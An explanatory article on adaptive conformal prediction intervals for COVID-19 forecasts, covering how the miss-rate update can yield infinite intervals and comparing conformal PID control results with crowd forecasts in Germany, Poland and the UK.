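Conformal prediction keeps the central forecast and sets the interval around it from past errors. With 100 past errors, a 95% interval extends above and below the forecast by the 95th smallest error, ignoring sign. This works if the next error is likely to resemble the earlier ones, which it isn't when a quiet period ends and a wave begins.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the miss rate after every outcome:

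$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the current interval, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, one miss lowers the rate to $0.05 + 0.01 \times (0.05 - 1) = 0.0405$, or 4.05%, so the next interval is wider. Five misses in a row lower it to 0.25%. Each hit raises the rate by only 0.05 percentage points, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss.

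Lowering the rate may not widen the interval enough. With 100 past errors, a rate of 0.25% makes the interval as wide as the largest of them, but a new wave can produce larger errors than any before. A sixth miss in a row would push the rate below zero, and the method then gives an infinitely wide interval. Each hit raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points, so a weekly forecaster would get infinitely wide intervals for 14 weeks.

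The method's main attraction is a guarantee about coverage that needs no assumptions about the data. Over $T$ forecasts, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1 - \alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

If the rate starts at 5% and the step is 0.01, this bound equals $96/T$. Bringing it down to one percentage point takes 9,600 forecasts, or about 185 years of weekly forecasts. The error on real data will usually be smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee is of little use over one epidemic. A step of 0.1 shortens the 185 years to about 20, but then a single miss is enough to make the next interval infinite. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) still describes the method as highly sensitive to the step size.

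Correct long-run coverage can also hide a run of misses at each wave. If 5 of 100 weekly outcomes fall outside the 95% intervals, coverage is exactly on target, even if all five misses came in the five weeks when cases took off. The hits in the other 95 weeks don't help a hospital that needed the upper limit during those five. The update can produce this pattern when the intervals start a wave too narrow, widen after several misses, and then stay too wide in the calm weeks that follow.

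Adaptive methods react more slowly at longer horizons. When a four-week-ahead forecast first misses, the forecaster has already issued forecasts for the next three weeks, so four misses can occur before the first correction takes effect.

### Tests on COVID-19 cases and deaths

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, avoided having to pick one step size by running eight versions, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128. They combined the versions, giving more weight to those that had recently done well. They tested this on one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties. The forecasts came from a regression that they refitted daily, using recent cases and a Facebook survey.

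In the four large urban counties with reported results, the method's coverage stayed near the 90% target through several waves. With a fixed miss rate, coverage swung widely in some counties and stayed off target in others. But each coverage figure is an average over 200 days. At 90% coverage, 200 days contain 20 misses, and the average would be the same if all 20 fell in the three weeks when a wave took off. The results show that the method corrects lasting errors, but they don't show that its intervals held at turning points.

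Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, report what happened during a wave. They borrowed the idea of a PID controller, a device that keeps a machine at a set level, such as a constant speed, by responding to its errors. Their method has three parts:

- After each miss it widens the interval by a set amount, and after each hit it narrows it by a smaller one. Because it adjusts the width directly and not the miss rate, this step can't produce an infinite interval.
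- It adds a correction based on the running total of misses above or below the target, which grows if misses keep piling up.
- A second model, the "scorecaster", predicts how large the next error will be.

With the scorecaster, the method can adjust its intervals before a miss. In the COVID-19 test, the scorecaster used past forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states to adjust the US hub ensemble's four-week-ahead death forecasts for California. In one ten-week stretch of the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's 80% intervals missed the count eight times because its forecasts were consistently too low. The adjusted intervals missed it three times, so coverage was 70% instead of 20%. The method sets the upper and lower limits separately, so it could raise the upper limit without lowering the lower one.

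Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the improvement to information from other states. Most of the models in the ensemble ignored links between states, but the winter wave hit much of the country at about the same time, so errors in other states were a sign that the California forecasts might also be wrong. They report similar gains in other states. The approach would probably help less in the first place a wave reaches.

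This is the best evidence here that adaptive intervals can help while a wave is rising, but the test was retrospective and the researchers set several constants by rule of thumb. They also warn that a scorecaster can make intervals less stable when the errors follow no predictable pattern.

### Forecasts by people

People can use information that is hard to put into a model, such as a government announcement. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts from researchers and volunteers from October 2020 to March 2021. Participants set a median and a range on a web page, and the team averaged their answers. In all, 32 people took part, but a typical combined forecast included only six of them.

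Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, repeated the exercise from May to August 2021 with 90 participants and a median of 17 per week. The table gives the crowd's WIS two weeks ahead, divided by that of the hub's ensemble of models:

| Crowd compared with the ensemble | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| United Kingdom, raw counts | 1.05 | 1.06 |
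| United Kingdom, logarithmic counts | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In Germany and Poland, people were better than the models at forecasting cases and worse at forecasting deaths. A model can calculate the delay between cases and deaths, while people have to estimate it by intuition. This pattern didn't recur in the UK, where whether people or models did better depended on the score used. The UK results cover only 13 forecast dates, and the hub's ensemble included the crowd's own forecast, which would have made their scores more similar.

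The crowd was badly overconfident about cases in Germany and Poland. Its 90% intervals contained 55% of the outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Its medians were good, so widening the intervals afterwards, as the conformal methods do, might have helped.

In the UK study, participants could also forecast the effective reproduction number and have a model convert it into cases and deaths. On the logarithmic scale, this worked about as well for cases as forecasting the counts directly. For deaths, the WIS was about twice the ensemble's. The model assumed a constant number of deaths per case while vaccination and the Delta variant were changing that number, and participants could neither adjust it nor see the death forecast their answers produced.

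### Did knowing about policy changes help?

Neither study recorded what participants knew about coming policies, so the evidence is indirect. The crowd and the models both missed the levelling-off of German cases in November 2020, but the crowd then adapted fastest and the hub ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that participants may have known about that month's partial lockdown and new testing rules. Participants could also have reacted to the new counts. Most of them lived in the UK, and the crowd was also the quickest to adapt in Poland.

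In the UK, knowing the policy could even have misled forecasters. The government lifted the last restrictions on 19 July 2021 under a plan it had published in advance, which gave people a reason to expect more cases, but cases had peaked two days earlier. The crowd and the hub ensemble overshot the peak and greatly overestimated cases for the next three weeks.

The two Polish teams that predicted the April 2021 peak remain the clearest success, but they could also estimate the size of the effect of new restrictions. The crowd studies can't separate the effect of knowing that a policy is coming from the effect of knowing how much it will matter. A direct test would be to ask the same people for forecasts just before and just after a government announces a restriction, with no new case counts in between.
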